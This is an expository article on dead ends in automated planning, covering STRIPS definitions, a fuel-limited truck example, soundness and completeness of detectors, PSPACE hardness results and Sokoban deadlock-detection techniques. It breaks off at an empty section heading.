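# Dead-end detection in automated planning, and what it offers learned agents that must avoid unrecoverable states

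## What is a dead end?

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing actions in advance. A planner is a program that takes a description of the present situation, the available actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that achieves the goal. A dead end is a situation from which no such sequence exists. A robot moving too fast to stop before a wall has reached a dead end. A player of the warehouse puzzle Sokoban reaches one by pushing a box into the wrong corner, because nothing can move the box out again, as *What Matters in Hierarchical Search for Combinatorial Reasoning Problems?* (2024) illustrates. *Towards Clause-Learning State Space Search* (Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2016) lists planning with limited resources and card games such as Solitaire among the many other tasks where bad decisions lead to dead ends.

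For a long time planners detected dead ends only as a by-product of their heuristic functions, which estimate how far a state is from the goal. When a heuristic returned an infinite distance, the planner discarded the state. *Traps, Invariants, and Dead-Ends* (Lipovetzky, Muise and Geffner, 2016) found that the leading classical planners still had no specific mechanism for detecting dead ends. The first planning competition for unsolvable tasks took place the same year. Interest now extends to software agents that run on language models. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) suggests that such an agent could act alone where it can undo an action at a small, guaranteed cost, and ask a person where it cannot. In the paper's example, a shopping agent may add an item to a cart freely but may need approval before it places an order that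 only an expensive return would reverse.

### States, actions and goals

Classical planning, the simplest form of the problem, assumes that the planner knows the current state completely, that each action has exactly one outcome, and that only actions change the state. Most work on dead ends uses STRIPS, a notation that Fikes and Nilsson introduced in 1971, or a close relative of it.

The building blocks are facts, statements that are either true or false, such as "the truck is in city A". A state is the set of facts that are true at one moment; every fact outside the set is false. An action *a* has three parts, each a set of facts:

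- the preconditions, pre(*a*), which must be true before the agent can take the action
- the add effects, add(*a*), which the action makes true
- the delete effects, del(*a*), which the action makes false.

An action is applicable in a state *s* if pre(*a*) ⊆ *s*, and applying it leads to the state (*s* \ del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*). The goal is also a set of facts, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state. A plan is a sequence of actions, each applicable in the state where it is taken, that leads from the initial state to a goal state. A state is reachable if some sequence of actions leads to it from the initial state. The planner's model is the description of the states, actions and goal.

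A dead end is a state from which no sequence of actions reaches a goal state. Authors differ on whether the state must also be reachable from the initial state. Hoffmann and Nebel (2001), in *The FF Planning System*, use the term only for reachable states. *Learning General Policies From Examples* (2025) does the same, and calls a reachable state "alive" if it is neither a goal state nor a dead end. Steinmetz and Hoffmann apply the term to every state without a plan, reachable or not. The difference rarely matters in practice, because a planner that searches forward from the initial state, or an agent that starts there, encounters only reachable states.

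### A truck with a limited tank

A small delivery problem illustrates the definitions. There are four cities, A, B, C and D, with a direct road between each pair. A truck starts in A with three units of fuel. It must visit B and C; D is optional. Each drive uses one unit, and the truck cannot refuel.

The model has twelve facts: four for the truck's position, four for the cities it has visited, and four for the fuel level, from fuel-3 to fuel-0. The facts at-A, visited-A and fuel-3 are true at the start. The goal is {visited-B, visited-C}. The only kind of action is a drive from one city *X* to another city *Y* with *k* units of fuel, where *k* is at least 1. Its preconditions are at-*X* and fuel-*k*. It adds at-*Y*, visited-*Y* and fuel-(*k*−1), and it deletes at-*X* and fuel-*k*.

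Twelve facts allow 2¹² = 4,096 sets, but most are impossible, such as those that put the truck in two cities at once or give it two fuel levels. Only 28 states are reachable. A reachable state is a dead end exactly when there are more required cities left to visit than units of fuel. Each drive burns one unit and visits at most one new city, so a truck with more cities left than units of fuel will run out before visiting them all. If it has at least as many units as cities left, it can drive straight to each in turn, because every city has a road to every other.

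Suppose the truck first drives to D. It has two units left and two required cities to visit, so a plan still exists, but with no room for error. If the truck now returns to A, it has one unit left for two cities and can no longer reach the goal. It can still drive, so it has an applicable action, and nothing in its immediate surroundings distinguishes this state from one that is alive.

### Irreversible actions, dead ends and traps

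An action is irreversible if the agent cannot restore the earlier state after taking it. Every drive in the example is irreversible because no action adds fuel, yet only ten of the 28 reachable states are dead ends. Of the rest, eight are goal states and ten are alive. The detour to D permanently wasted a unit of fuel but left the goal reachable. Faber, Morak and Chrpa (2021) likewise write in *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* only that irreversible actions "might" lead to dead ends.

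Any action that takes an agent from an alive state into a dead end must be irreversible. If the agent could return to the alive state, it could then follow a plan from there to the goal, so the state it had entered would not be a dead end.

If a task has a plan, and the agent can undo every action wherever it is applicable, then no reachable state is a dead end. From any reachable state, the agent can undo its actions in reverse order until it is back at the start, then follow the plan. Hoffmann (2005), in *Where "Ignoring Delete Lists" Works*, proves a version of this for tasks in which each action has a single inverse. Koehler and Hoffmann (2000), in *On Reasonable and Forced Goal Orderings*, had already reached the same conclusion, and added that most benchmark problems of the time were of this kind. The result holds only if a plan exists. If the truck had to visit a fifth city with no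 road to it, the initial state would already be a dead end, and undoing actions would only move the truck from one dead end to another.

The guarantee gives a sufficient condition, but many tasks that fail it have no dead ends. Hoffmann calls such tasks "harmless". In one of his examples, which is about changing tyres, a wheel can be inflated but not deflated, and neither the goal nor any other action requires a flat wheel.

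Whether an action counts as reversible also depends on what the model contains. Without the fuel facts, the truck problem becomes very close to a standard test domain called Simple-Tsp, in which a vehicle can move between any two locations and the model records the places visited. There, driving back restores everything that was true before, plus an extra "visited" fact or two that can only help, and Hoffmann shows that this is enough to rule out dead ends in a solvable task. Put the fuel back and the same return journey no longer undoes anything that matters. A modeller who leaves out a resource can therefore make an irreversible action look reversible. Cost raises a similar difficulty. In the shopping example of Canonaco and colleagues, removing an item from the cart costs 1, while getting back to a full cart after an order has shipped costs at least 12, made up of the return, a new search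 and another addition to the cart. A yes-or-no definition treats both as reversible. (How a planner can test whether an action has a way back is a separate problem.)

A trap is a set of states that no action leaves. The states with at most one unit of fuel form a trap, because the fuel level never rises. These 24 states include all eight goal states and six other states that are alive, so a state in this trap is not necessarily a dead end. The states in a trap are all dead ends exactly when the trap contains no goal state. The ten dead ends in the example form such a trap, because each drive lowers the fuel by one and the number of required cities by at most one, so a fuel shortfall never shrinks.

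Definitions of a trap also vary. Lipovetzky and colleagues define a trap as a condition that, once true, stays true in every state the agent can reach afterwards, and they treat the exclusion of the goal as an additional requirement. *Search and Learn* (Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2017) includes that requirement in the definition, so every state in a trap is a dead end. The broader definition is more convenient when the goal may change.

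Dead ends, unlike irreversible actions, are always relative to a goal. The truck problem has the same 28 reachable states whatever the goal, but five of them are dead ends if the truck must visit only B, ten if it must visit B and C, and fifteen if it must visit B, C and D. The state in which the truck has gone to D and back is a dead end if it must visit both B and C, but not if it must visit only one of them. An agent that does not yet know its next task therefore cannot tell from the dead ends of its current task which actions will make the next one impossible.

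### Sound and complete detectors

A dead-end detector is a test that flags some states as dead ends. Steinmetz and Hoffmann define it as a function that returns either ∞ ("dead end") or 0 ("don't know") for each state, with no value for "safe".

A detector is sound if it flags only true dead ends, and complete if it flags every dead end. Two rules for the truck show that a detector can have one property without the other. The "empty tank" rule flags a state if there is no fuel left and a required city is still unvisited. The "all cities" rule flags a state if there are more unvisited cities, counting the optional city D, than units of fuel.

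| Route so far | Fuel left | Required cities left | Dead end? | "Empty tank" rule | "All cities" rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | B, C | no | no flag | no flag |
| A, D | 2 | B, C | no | no flag | no flag |
| A, D, A | 1 | B, C | yes | no flag (missed) | flag |
| A, B, A | 1 | C | no | no flag | flag (false alarm) |
| A, D, A, D | 0 | B, C | yes | flag | flag |

The "empty tank" rule is sound but incomplete, because it misses the dead end after the trip to D and back and flags it only one drive later, when the tank is empty. The "all cities" rule is complete because it never undercounts the required cities, but it is unsound. After a trip to B and back, it reports a dead end even though the truck has fuel for C and does not need to visit D. A rule that compares the fuel with only the required cities is both sound and complete.

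Either property is easy to obtain without the other: a detector that never flags a state is sound, and one that flags every state is complete. Steinmetz and Hoffmann use the first as a baseline. Obtaining both is harder, because applying a sound and complete detector to the initial state would determine whether the task has a plan. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) describes such a detector for problems where actions can have several outcomes, but it works through every state, which is feasible only when there are few of them.

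Planners generally use sound detectors, which flag only true dead ends but may miss some. A missed dead end creates extra work for the planner. A false alarm is more serious because the planner discards flagged states, so it may lose the only route to the goal and report that a solvable task has no plan.

### Searching and acting

Dead ends can add considerable work to a search. Steinmetz and Hoffmann describe a truck that must swap two packages between two cities, starting from a third. The job takes three drives, but the truck has fuel for only two, so the initial state is a dead end. To establish this, a standard search must explore every sequence of actions with at most two drives, including two very similar branches that differ in which city the truck visits first. The only loss is computing time, because the states are records in the planner's memory and the planner can try another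 branch when one fails.

This holds even for a planner that commits to its choices. Hoffmann and Nebel's planner, FF, begins with a form of hill-climbing. It searches for a state that looks closer to the goal, adds the actions that lead there to its plan, and never reconsiders them. This method always finds a plan if the task has no dead ends, but otherwise it can run into one and fail. FF then discards this work and starts a more thorough search from the initial state. Hoffmann and Nebel also tried restarting the hill-climbing with random variations, but found no test task where a new attempt did significantly better than the one before. They concluded that the tasks on which the method failed had too many dead ends to avoid by chance. FF could still return to the initial state after each failure, because it was only planning and had not carried out any actions.

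*Agent-Centered Search* (Koenig, 2001) distinguishes offline planning, where the agent completes its plan before acting, from methods that interleave planning with execution. In offline planning, the whole search takes place in memory, so if the model is accurate, the agent takes its first step with a complete plan. An agent that interleaves the two commits to actions before its plan is complete. *Avoiding Dead Ends in Real-Time Heuristic Search* (Cserna, Doyle and colleagues, 2018) studies agents that must choose their next action within a fixed time, often before they have found a complete route to the goal, so they cannot be sure that the action leads there.

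After a failure, an agent that has already acted also has to try any alternative from the state it is now in. The acting system in *Deliberative Acting, Online Planning and Learning with Hierarchical Operational Models* (2020) looks for another method when an action fails, but it chooses among the methods that apply in the current state, which may differ from the state in which it made its first choice. If the trip to D turns out to be a mistake, a planner can go back to the state where the truck is in A with three units of fuel, while a driver who has made the trip and returned to A has only one unit left.

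The two kinds of detector error therefore have different consequences for an acting agent than for a searching planner. If the detector misses a dead end, the agent can lose any chance of reaching its goal. A false alarm may only force a detour, although a detector that raises too many will leave the agent with no action it can accept as safe. Soundness protects a searching planner from discarding its only plan, but it does not protect an acting agent from the dead ends that the detector misses. Cserna and colleagues note that unless a detector is always perfect, the agent may still enter a dead end.

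## How hard is it to tell whether a state is a dead end?

A state is a dead end exactly when the task that starts from it has no plan. Recognising dead ends is therefore as hard as deciding whether a planning task has a plan. Bylander (1994) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* that this problem is PSPACE-complete, so nobody expects a fast method that works for every task.

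### Plan existence and PSPACE

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no problems by how the time or memory they require grows with the length of the input. For plan existence, the input is a list of the facts, the actions, the initial state and the goal. Three classes matter most here:

- P contains the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input length.
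- NP contains the problems for which every "yes" has a short proof that a computer can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

P lies inside NP, and NP lies inside PSPACE. Most researchers expect the three classes to differ, and the hardness results for classical planning depend on that expectation. A problem in PSPACE is PSPACE-complete if a computer can translate every other problem in PSPACE into it in polynomial time. A fast method for any PSPACE-complete problem would therefore solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

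Plan existence is in PSPACE even though plans can be extremely long. A task with *n* facts has at most 2ⁿ states, and any loop that returns to an earlier state can be cut from a plan, so the shortest plan has fewer than 2ⁿ steps. Bylander's algorithm checks whether a plan exists without storing the plan. To check whether one state can lead to another within *N* steps, it tries every possible halfway state and checks each half separately, allowing *N*/2 steps for each. It keeps halving until it only has to check whether a single action leads from one state to the other. It stores only a few states at a time for each of the roughly *n* levels of halving. The running time is enormous, but PSPACE limits only memory.

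Bylander showed that plan existence is also among the hardest problems in PSPACE by translating Turing machines into planning tasks. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time. In the planning task, facts record the symbol on each square, the position of the machine's head and its internal state. Three actions carry out each step of the computation. One combines the position, internal state and symbol into a single fact, one rewrites the symbol, and one moves the head. If the machine uses only a polynomial amount of tape, the task has a polynomial number of facts and actions, and it has a plan exactly when the machine accepts its input.

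Swapping the yes and no answers of an algorithm for plan existence turns it into an algorithm for recognising dead ends. The swap takes no extra memory, so PSPACE is closed under complement, and recognising dead ends is PSPACE-complete, like plan existence. The problem is still PSPACE-complete if the definition also requires the state to be reachable, because reachability is itself a plan-existence problem, with the state in question as the goal.

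### A counter with a very long plan

A small task can have an exponentially long shortest plan. Bäckström and Jonsson (2014), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, write a binary counter with *n* bits as a planning task with only *n* actions. The bits are numbered from right to left, and each bit has two facts, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. The action *aᵢ* is applicable if bit *i* is 0 and every bit to its right is 1. It sets bit *i* to 1 and the bits to its right to 0, which adds 1 to the binary number. All bits start at 0, and the goal is for all of them to be 1.

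With three bits, the plan is *a₁*, *a₂*, *a₁*, *a₃*, *a₁*, *a₂*, *a₁*, and the counter runs through 000, 001, 010, 011, 100, 101, 110 and 111. Each state before the goal allows only one action, so there is no shorter plan. For *n* bits, the plan has 2ⁿ − 1 steps, which is seven for three bits and 1,048,575 for twenty.

A slight change turns the initial state into a dead end. Suppose the agent starts with a key and must still hold it at the end. In one version of the task, no action affects the key. In another, the action *aₙ*, which sets the leftmost bit to 1, destroys it, and nothing can replace it. The second version has no plan, because the leftmost bit must become 1 and only *aₙ* can change it. But *aₙ* is applicable only when all the other bits are 1, so it is first applied at step 2ⁿ⁻¹. With twenty bits, a detector that simulates the first 500,000 steps will find the same states in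 both versions. The same is true of a detector that looks ahead any other fixed number of steps, if the counter has enough bits.

The argument about the leftmost bit needs no simulation to show that the second version is unsolvable. Bylander's result applies to such arguments as well as to lookahead. Unless P equals PSPACE, no polynomial-time method recognises every dead end.

Even finding a short plan is hard. *The Complexity of Planning Revisited* (2012) shows that STRIPS planning is W[2]-complete when parameterized by plan length. Under standard assumptions, this rules out an algorithm whose running time is exponential only in the plan length and polynomial in the size of the task.

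### Why some dead ends have no short proof

The proof for the counter with the fragile key takes two sentences, although the search it replaces takes half a million steps. But unless NP equals PSPACE, some unsolvable tasks have no proof, in any format, that has polynomial length and can be checked in polynomial time. If every unsolvable task had such a proof, unsolvability would be in NP. Every problem in PSPACE would then be in NP too, because unsolvability is PSPACE-complete.

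Planners can still produce certificates of unsolvability. *Unsolvability Certificates for Classical Planning* (Eriksson, Röger and Helmert, 2017) defines certificates that exist for every unsolvable task and that, in suitable representations, a program can check in time polynomial in the certificate's length. The difficulty is that certificates can be very long. *Certifying Planning Systems* (Eriksson, 2019) explicitly allows them to be exponentially longer than the task description.

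Edelkamp, Fink and colleagues (2026) point out in *Intermediate Results on the Complexity of STRIPS^1_1* that long plans alone would not prove that short certificates are impossible, since a solvable task might have a short proof other than its plan. Bäckström and Jonsson give the example of 3S, a restricted class of tasks in which plans can be exponentially long but a planner can always decide in polynomial time whether one exists.

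### Restrictions that help, and some that do not

A planner doesn't need a detector if it knows in advance that a task has no dead ends, but Hoffmann and Nebel proved that deciding this is also PSPACE-complete. We can add to any task a reset action that is always applicable and restores the initial state. If the original task has a plan, the agent can reset from anywhere and follow it, so the new task has no dead ends. If the original has no plan, neither does the new one, so its initial state is a dead end. A test for whether a task has no dead ends would therefore also decide whether a plan exists. By contrast, a planner can check in polynomial time whether every action has an inverse, the sufficient condition from the previous section.

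Restricting the problem to a single type of puzzle does not necessarily make it easier either. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that deciding whether a Sokoban position has a solution is PSPACE-complete when the warehouse can be any size. Recognising unsolvable positions is equally hard.

*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (2014) shows that plan existence remains PSPACE-complete even if the agent can never return to an earlier state. The counter is one such task, since its value only rises, and it still takes exponentially many steps. A limited resource helps more if every action uses some of it. In the truck problem from the previous section, the number of fuel facts limits the length of any plan, so a plan is a short proof that the task is solvable, and plan existence is in NP. The problem can still be hard if some roads are missing and the truck has just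 enough fuel to enter each remaining city once. The problem is then to find a route through all the cities without repeats, which is a well-known NP-complete problem.

Bylander identified several restrictions under which plan existence, and therefore the recognition of dead ends, takes only polynomial time:

- Actions only add facts, and their preconditions only require facts to be true. No action can then interfere with another, so the planner can apply everything applicable until no new facts appear, then check the goal. (The delete relaxation has polynomial cost for this reason.)
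- Each action adds or deletes a single fact, and preconditions only require facts to be true. Adding a fact never blocks an action, so a plan can make all its additions first and all its deletions afterwards. The planner only has to find a suitable state in between.
- Actions have no preconditions. The planner can build the plan backwards, placing last any action that does not violate the goal. Earlier actions can then ignore whatever that action will achieve.
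- Each action has at most one precondition, and the number of goal facts is below a fixed limit. Working backwards, each goal fact depends on at most one earlier condition, so the planner never has to track more conditions than there are goal facts.

Relaxing these restrictions slightly makes the problem hard again. If actions only add facts but may require other facts to be false, plan existence becomes NP-complete, because adding one fact can block the action that would have added another. If the only restriction is a limit of two preconditions and two effects per action, plan existence is PSPACE-complete.

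Two preconditions and one effect per action are enough to make the problem PSPACE-complete, according to a proof that Edelkamp and colleagues recount. Bylander had earlier suspected that a single effect and a fixed number of preconditions would make it easier. Edelkamp and colleagues left the case of one precondition and one effect open in February 2026. Their computer search showed that with five facts, the shortest plan for a problem in this class can have up to 29 actions, close to the limit of 31 set by the number of states. With six facts, the maximum is only 39, against a limit of 63. These results fit the conjecture that the length of shortest plans in this class does not grow exponentially, but two cases are not enough to establish it.

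### Uncertainty and numbers

The results so far assume that each action has one outcome and that the agent knows the current state. If an action can have several outcomes, "the agent can reach the goal" may mean either that it can get there with luck or that some plan reaches the goal with probability 1. Deciding whether the agent can get there with luck is still PSPACE-complete, because a planner can treat each outcome as a separate action and choose the favourable one. If the agent always observes the full state, deciding whether some plan reaches the goal with probability 1 is EXPTIME-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable in exponential time. P and EXPTIME are provably different, so no polynomial-time method exists for this second problem, whether or not P equals PSPACE.

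Jussi Rintanen showed in 2004 that the same problem is 2-EXPTIME-complete if the agent observes only part of the state. The time required can then grow as an exponential of an exponential. An agent that is unsure of its state has to reason about the set of states it might be in. With *n* facts, there are 2ⁿ possible states and 2 to the power 2ⁿ sets of states.

Malte Helmert proved in 2002 that plan existence is undecidable in general for tasks whose numeric variables have no upper limit, which means that no algorithm gives the correct answer for every such task in finite time. Two unbounded counters that actions can raise, lower and compare with zero are enough to imitate any computer program, so a general test for plans would also determine which programs eventually stop, and no algorithm can do that. A systematic search will eventually find a plan if one exists, but it may run forever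 if none does, and so never confirm that the state is a dead end.

Limiting plan length avoids this problem but makes "unsolvable" a weaker claim. *Exploring Inevitable Waypoints for Unsolvability Explanation in Hybrid Planning Problems* (Sarwar and Ray, 2025) studies systems that combine discrete actions with continuous change, such as a rover whose battery drains as it drives. The paper includes a maximum number of actions in the problem definition, so "unsolvable" means only that no plan exists within that limit.

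In 1999, Omid Madani, Steve Hanks and Anne Condon proved that it is also undecidable whether some plan reaches the goal with a probability above a given threshold, when observation is partial and the number of steps is unlimited. Rintanen's problem, which concerns success with probability 1, is decidable.

### What the limits mean for a particular detector

Worst-case results apply to methods that must be right about every task in a class, so they do not show how many dead ends a fast detector will miss in a given domain. The truck problem with a road between every pair of cities meets none of Bylander's restrictions, yet comparing the fuel with the number of required cities immediately identifies every dead end. Hoffmann examined solvable tasks from 30 benchmark domains and found that the delete relaxation misses no dead ends in 24 of the domains, though some of those 24 have no dead ends.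 *Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) also observes that planners succeed in many domains even though planning is hard in general, and notes that Bylander attributed this success to methods tailored to particular domains.

Learning a detector from data does not remove the worst-case limit, even if training happens only once and uses a lot of computation. Bäckström and Jonsson consider a planner that receives extra information about a set of facts and actions, such as the weights of a trained neural network. The information may come from any source and take any amount of computation to prepare, but its length must be polynomial in the length of the description of those facts and actions. If a polynomial-time algorithm could use it to decide, for every initial state and goal, whether a plan exists, the polynomial hierarchy, a series of complexity classes between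 NP and PSPACE, would collapse to one of its lower levels. Most researchers consider this very unlikely.

Their proof uses the binary counter again, this time to run through every assignment of true or false to *n* variables. The initial state selects a set of logical conditions on the variables. Before each increase of the counter, the plan must identify a selected condition that the current assignment violates. If an assignment satisfies all the selected conditions, the counter stops there and the goal can't be reached. The initial state is therefore a dead end exactly when such an assignment exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

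The actions and the goal stay the same for every set of conditions on *n* variables, and only the initial state changes. The same is true for a detector trained for one environment and one goal. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, a learned detector of polynomial size and running time must miss dead ends or raise false alarms in some environments.

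## How do Sokoban solvers recognise deadlocks?

A deadlock is a dead end in Sokoban. Because Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, solvers rely on detectors that catch some deadlocks and miss others.

### Pushing without pulling

Hiroyuki Imabayashi invented Sokoban in 1981. A puzzle consists of walls, floor squares, a player, some boxes and as many goal squares as boxes. The player moves one square at a time, up, down, left or right, and pushes a box by walking into it. The square beyond the box must be empty, so the player can push only one box at a time. The player cannot pull boxes. The puzzle ends when every box is on a goal square, and any box can go on any goal.

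To push a box left or right, the player needs the squares on both sides of it to be free, one to stand on and one for the box to move into. A wall on either side therefore rules out both pushes, and a wall above or below rules out both vertical pushes. A box in a corner has a wall on one side and another above or below it, so the player, who cannot pull boxes, can never move it again.

A box against a long straight wall is less obviously stuck. The player can still push it along the wall, but can never get between the box and the wall to push it away. If the wall has no gap and there is no goal square along it, the position is a deadlock.

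### Dead squares, frozen boxes and enclosed areas

The simplest detector looks for dead squares, from which a box could not reach any goal even if it were the only box in the puzzle. The solver in *Solvable Sokoban Without a Solver via Diffusion* (2026) finds them by working backwards. It places a box on each goal in turn and pulls it in every possible way. Each pull is a push in reverse, so the box reaches exactly the squares from which the player could push it to that goal. Squares that the box cannot reach from any goal are dead.

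Suppose an empty room is five squares wide and four high, with one goal that is not next to a wall. The player can pull a box from the goal onto any of the six interior squares, but not onto an edge square, because the player would have to step back into the wall. The other 14 squares are therefore dead. If the goal is instead in the middle of the top row, the player can also pull the box along that row to the squares next to the corners, so only 11 squares are dead.

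Other boxes can block a box's moves but can't make new ones possible, so one box on a dead square is enough to prove a deadlock. A solver needs to compute the dead squares only once per puzzle.

The next detector looks for frozen boxes, which the player can never push again. Two boxes side by side against a wall are both frozen, because the wall prevents pushes towards or away from it and each box blocks the other from being pushed along it. If either box is not on a goal, the position is a deadlock. According to the documentation of JSoko, a Sokoban program, the box that is not on a goal need not be the one just pushed. Two frozen boxes that are both on goals do not cause a deadlock by themselves, but they act as walls and can block another box from its goal.

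Deadlocks are harder to recognise when the boxes can still move. Sometimes each box can reach a goal, but two boxes can reach only the same one. A solver can detect this by trying to assign every box to a different goal. In other cases, a push creates a corral, JSoko's term for an area the player can no longer enter. The boxes along its edge may still move inwards, yet none can reach a goal. JSoko treats the corral as a small separate puzzle and checks whether the player can push a box out of it or bring all the boxes to goals. Pushing a box out may not help, because it may close off another area with the same problem. A thorough check therefore requires its own search, and according to JSoko's documentation, most deadlocks remain undetected.

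### Rolling Stone's deadlock tables

Junghanns and Schaeffer (2001), in *Sokoban*, describe Rolling Stone, a solver they developed over three years by adding one technique at a time. After each addition, they ran it on the same 90 puzzles, with a limit of 20 million search positions per puzzle. The puzzles' solutions range from 97 to 674 pushes, and a single position can offer up to 136 pushes.

Rolling Stone used a standard algorithm called IDA*, which follows sequences of pushes as long as their estimated total length stays below a limit, and raises the limit if it finds no solution. With only a good estimate of the remaining distance, Rolling Stone solved none of the 90 puzzles. It solved five when it remembered positions it had already searched, but four when it also tried promising pushes first.

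Junghanns and Schaeffer then added deadlock tables. Before Rolling Stone attempted any puzzle, a separate search went through all placements of boxes and walls in a region of 4 by 5 squares and recorded which were deadlocks. During the main search, Rolling Stone checked the tables before each push and skipped any push that would create a recorded deadlock.

The dead-square test had already removed about 20% of the available pushes, and the tables removed almost another 20%. The saving compounds with every push, so for a solution of 97 pushes, a 20% cut divides the number of possible sequences by more than two billion. Because a Sokoban position allows twelve pushes on average, about 10⁹⁵ sequences still remain. The tables reduced the search on puzzle 38 from 2.5 million positions to 460,000, but they brought only one more puzzle, number 2, within the limit, raising the total from four to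 five.

A slide titled *Turn one enhancement off*, from a 1999 talk on Rolling Stone, reports the opposite experiment. By then the solver could solve 53 puzzles, and it still solved 52 without the deadlock tables. Other techniques added in the meantime, especially the pattern search described below, could probably find many of the same deadlocks.

The tables miss many deadlocks because an entry has to be valid whatever lies outside its 20 squares. Suppose a row of boxes blocks the entrance to a room. If the player can walk round to a second door, the boxes may be easy to clear, but if another box blocks that door, the position may be a deadlock. The second door could be fifteen squares away, outside the area the table covers. Junghanns and Schaeffer note that a deadlock can involve anything from one box to all the boxes in the puzzle.

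A larger region would catch more deadlocks, but the number of arrangements grows too fast. If each square can contain a wall, a box or nothing, a 4 by 5 region has 3²⁰ arrangements, or about 3.5 billion, and a 5 by 6 region has about 206 trillion.

### Pattern search

Three further techniques raised Rolling Stone's total to 24 puzzles. Junghanns and Schaeffer then added pattern search, which looks for deadlocks during the main search and can combine boxes from anywhere in the puzzle. It works as follows:

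1. Make a test maze with the same walls and goals as the puzzle, but place only the box that the player has just pushed in it. If the push has created a deadlock, this box must be part of it.
2. Look for a solution to the test maze. If there is none, the boxes in it form a deadlock, so go to step 4.
3. If there is a solution, compare it with the real position. If another box stands on a square that a box has to cross, add it to the test maze. Otherwise, look for a box on a square where the player has to walk, and add that one. Then repeat step 2. If no box obstructs the solution, stop without reporting a deadlock.
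4. Remove each box in turn and search again. If the others still form a deadlock, leave that box out. Save the boxes that remain as a pattern.

The procedure also gives up if the test maze contains too many boxes or the search takes too long. Junghanns and Schaeffer illustrate it with a position in which four rounds are enough:

| Round | Boxes in the test maze | Result | Next box to add |
|---|---|---|---|
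| 1 | the box just pushed | a solution in five pushes | a box on the first box's route |
| 2 | two | a solution | a box where the player must walk to get behind the first box |
| 3 | three | a solution | a fourth box that obstructs it |
| 4 | four | no solution | none, because this is a deadlock |

Step 4 then removes the second box because the other three already form a deadlock. At least one other box in the position is never added to the test maze because it does not block any of the solutions.

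Leaving boxes out cannot make a solvable position look deadlocked. If the full position had a solution, the player could follow the same route in the test maze, walking wherever the solution pushes a missing box, and the remaining boxes would still reach their goals. So if the test maze has no solution, neither does the full position, nor any later position that contains the same pattern. Rolling Stone can discard those positions without repeating the proof. The procedure also finds groups of boxes that need more pushes than the distance estimate allows for, and Rolling Stone raises the estimate in later positions that contain them.

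Pattern search doubled the number of solved puzzles from 24 to 48. In the 1999 experiment, switching it off reduced the total from 53 to 32, a loss of 21 puzzles, while only one puzzle depended on the tables.

Pattern search requires many extra searches, which count towards the limit of 20 million positions. Rolling Stone had previously failed on puzzle 53, but solved it with pattern search. The main search needed only 159 positions, fewer than the 186 pushes in the solution, but the total was 22,310, so more than 99% of the work went into looking for patterns. On puzzle 78, which was already easy, pattern search cut the main search from 465 positions to 64 but raised the total to 4,451. Junghanns and Schaeffer found that the savings generally outweighed the extra work, except in searches of under 20,000 positions.

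They therefore ran a pattern search only when a separate estimate suggested it would find something. They also limited the number of saved patterns, because comparing each position with a long list takes time, and discarded those unused for longest. They estimate that such rules for when to use a technique took about 10% of the programming effort but 90% of the tuning.

Other parts of Rolling Stone did risk losing solutions. A technique called goal macros made the solver push a box all the way to a goal whenever it could, ignoring every alternative. This assumes that a box in the goal area never has to move again. Puzzle 50 can only be solved by pushing boxes through the goal area, so Rolling Stone could not solve it with goal macros. Yet goal macros were even more valuable than pattern search in the 1999 experiment, where the solver managed only 21 puzzles without them.

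### Tables for a single maze

In *Towards deadlock free Sokoban*, Cazenave and Jouandeau (2010) returned to precomputed tables but built a separate set for each puzzle. These tables can include boxes anywhere in the maze and account for its actual walls and goals.

Some Sokoban solvers use tables of deadlocks built by retrograde analysis, a method of working backwards that researchers had already used for chess endgames. The analysis starts with simple deadlocks, such as a box in a corner, and then examines larger groups of boxes. A group is a deadlock if every possible push leads to a deadlock already in the tables. Each new deadlock may turn earlier positions into deadlocks too, so the program steps back through the pushes that could have led to it and checks those positions, repeating this until it finds no more deadlocks. The tables also record the player's location, because the same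 boxes may be harmless if the player is on the other side of them.

This rule misses deadlocks in which the player can push boxes back and forth forever but can never bring them to a goal. Each of those positions leads to at least one other that the program hasn't marked as a deadlock, so it never marks any of them. For groups of five or more boxes, Cazenave and Jouandeau also used a shortcut that considers only positions one push away from a smaller deadlock. For five boxes in puzzle 13, the shortcut took ten seconds instead of 40 minutes, but recorded 684 deadlocks instead of 762.

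Even with the shortcut, the time increased steeply with the number of boxes. The ten-box table for puzzle 13 took two and a quarter hours, and the twelve-box table took more than 33 hours.

With the tables, Cazenave and Jouandeau could use a greedy search, which always continues from the position whose boxes seem closest to the goals. Without good deadlock detection, such a search spends most of its time in positions that look promising but have no solution. They tried it on 25 puzzles, with a limit of a million positions each, and it solved one without the tables and 23 with them. On puzzle 16, which has 15 boxes, tables for groups of up to three boxes were not enough. The search needed 56,941 positions with four-box tables and 623 with eight-box tables. Larger tables did not help further. On puzzle 13, extending the tables from eight boxes to twelve took more than 30 hours and cut the search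 by 43 positions out of 1,414.

The count of 23 is too high. To save work, the program removed each box as soon as it entered a goal area, and Cazenave and Jouandeau acknowledge that this made their solutions to puzzles 15 and 18 invalid. They name five other puzzles that Rolling Stone could not solve and for which their solutions remained valid despite this simplification.

They also added their tables to Rolling Stone itself. The search became smaller on most puzzles, but on puzzle 8 it grew from about 336,000 positions to 408,000. They suggest that the tables cut off parts of the search where Rolling Stone would have found patterns useful elsewhere.

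Solving a puzzle in reverse avoids many of these checks. *Sokoban* (Takes, 2008) describes a method that starts with every box on a goal and pulls the boxes back towards their starting squares. Every position it reaches has a solution, because the player can push the boxes back to the goals. But the reverse search can still reach dead ends, from which no series of pulls leads to the starting position. In one of Cazenave and Jouandeau's tests, the reverse search was one move from the starting position after 495,112 positions, but could not make that move.

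### What stored patterns depend on

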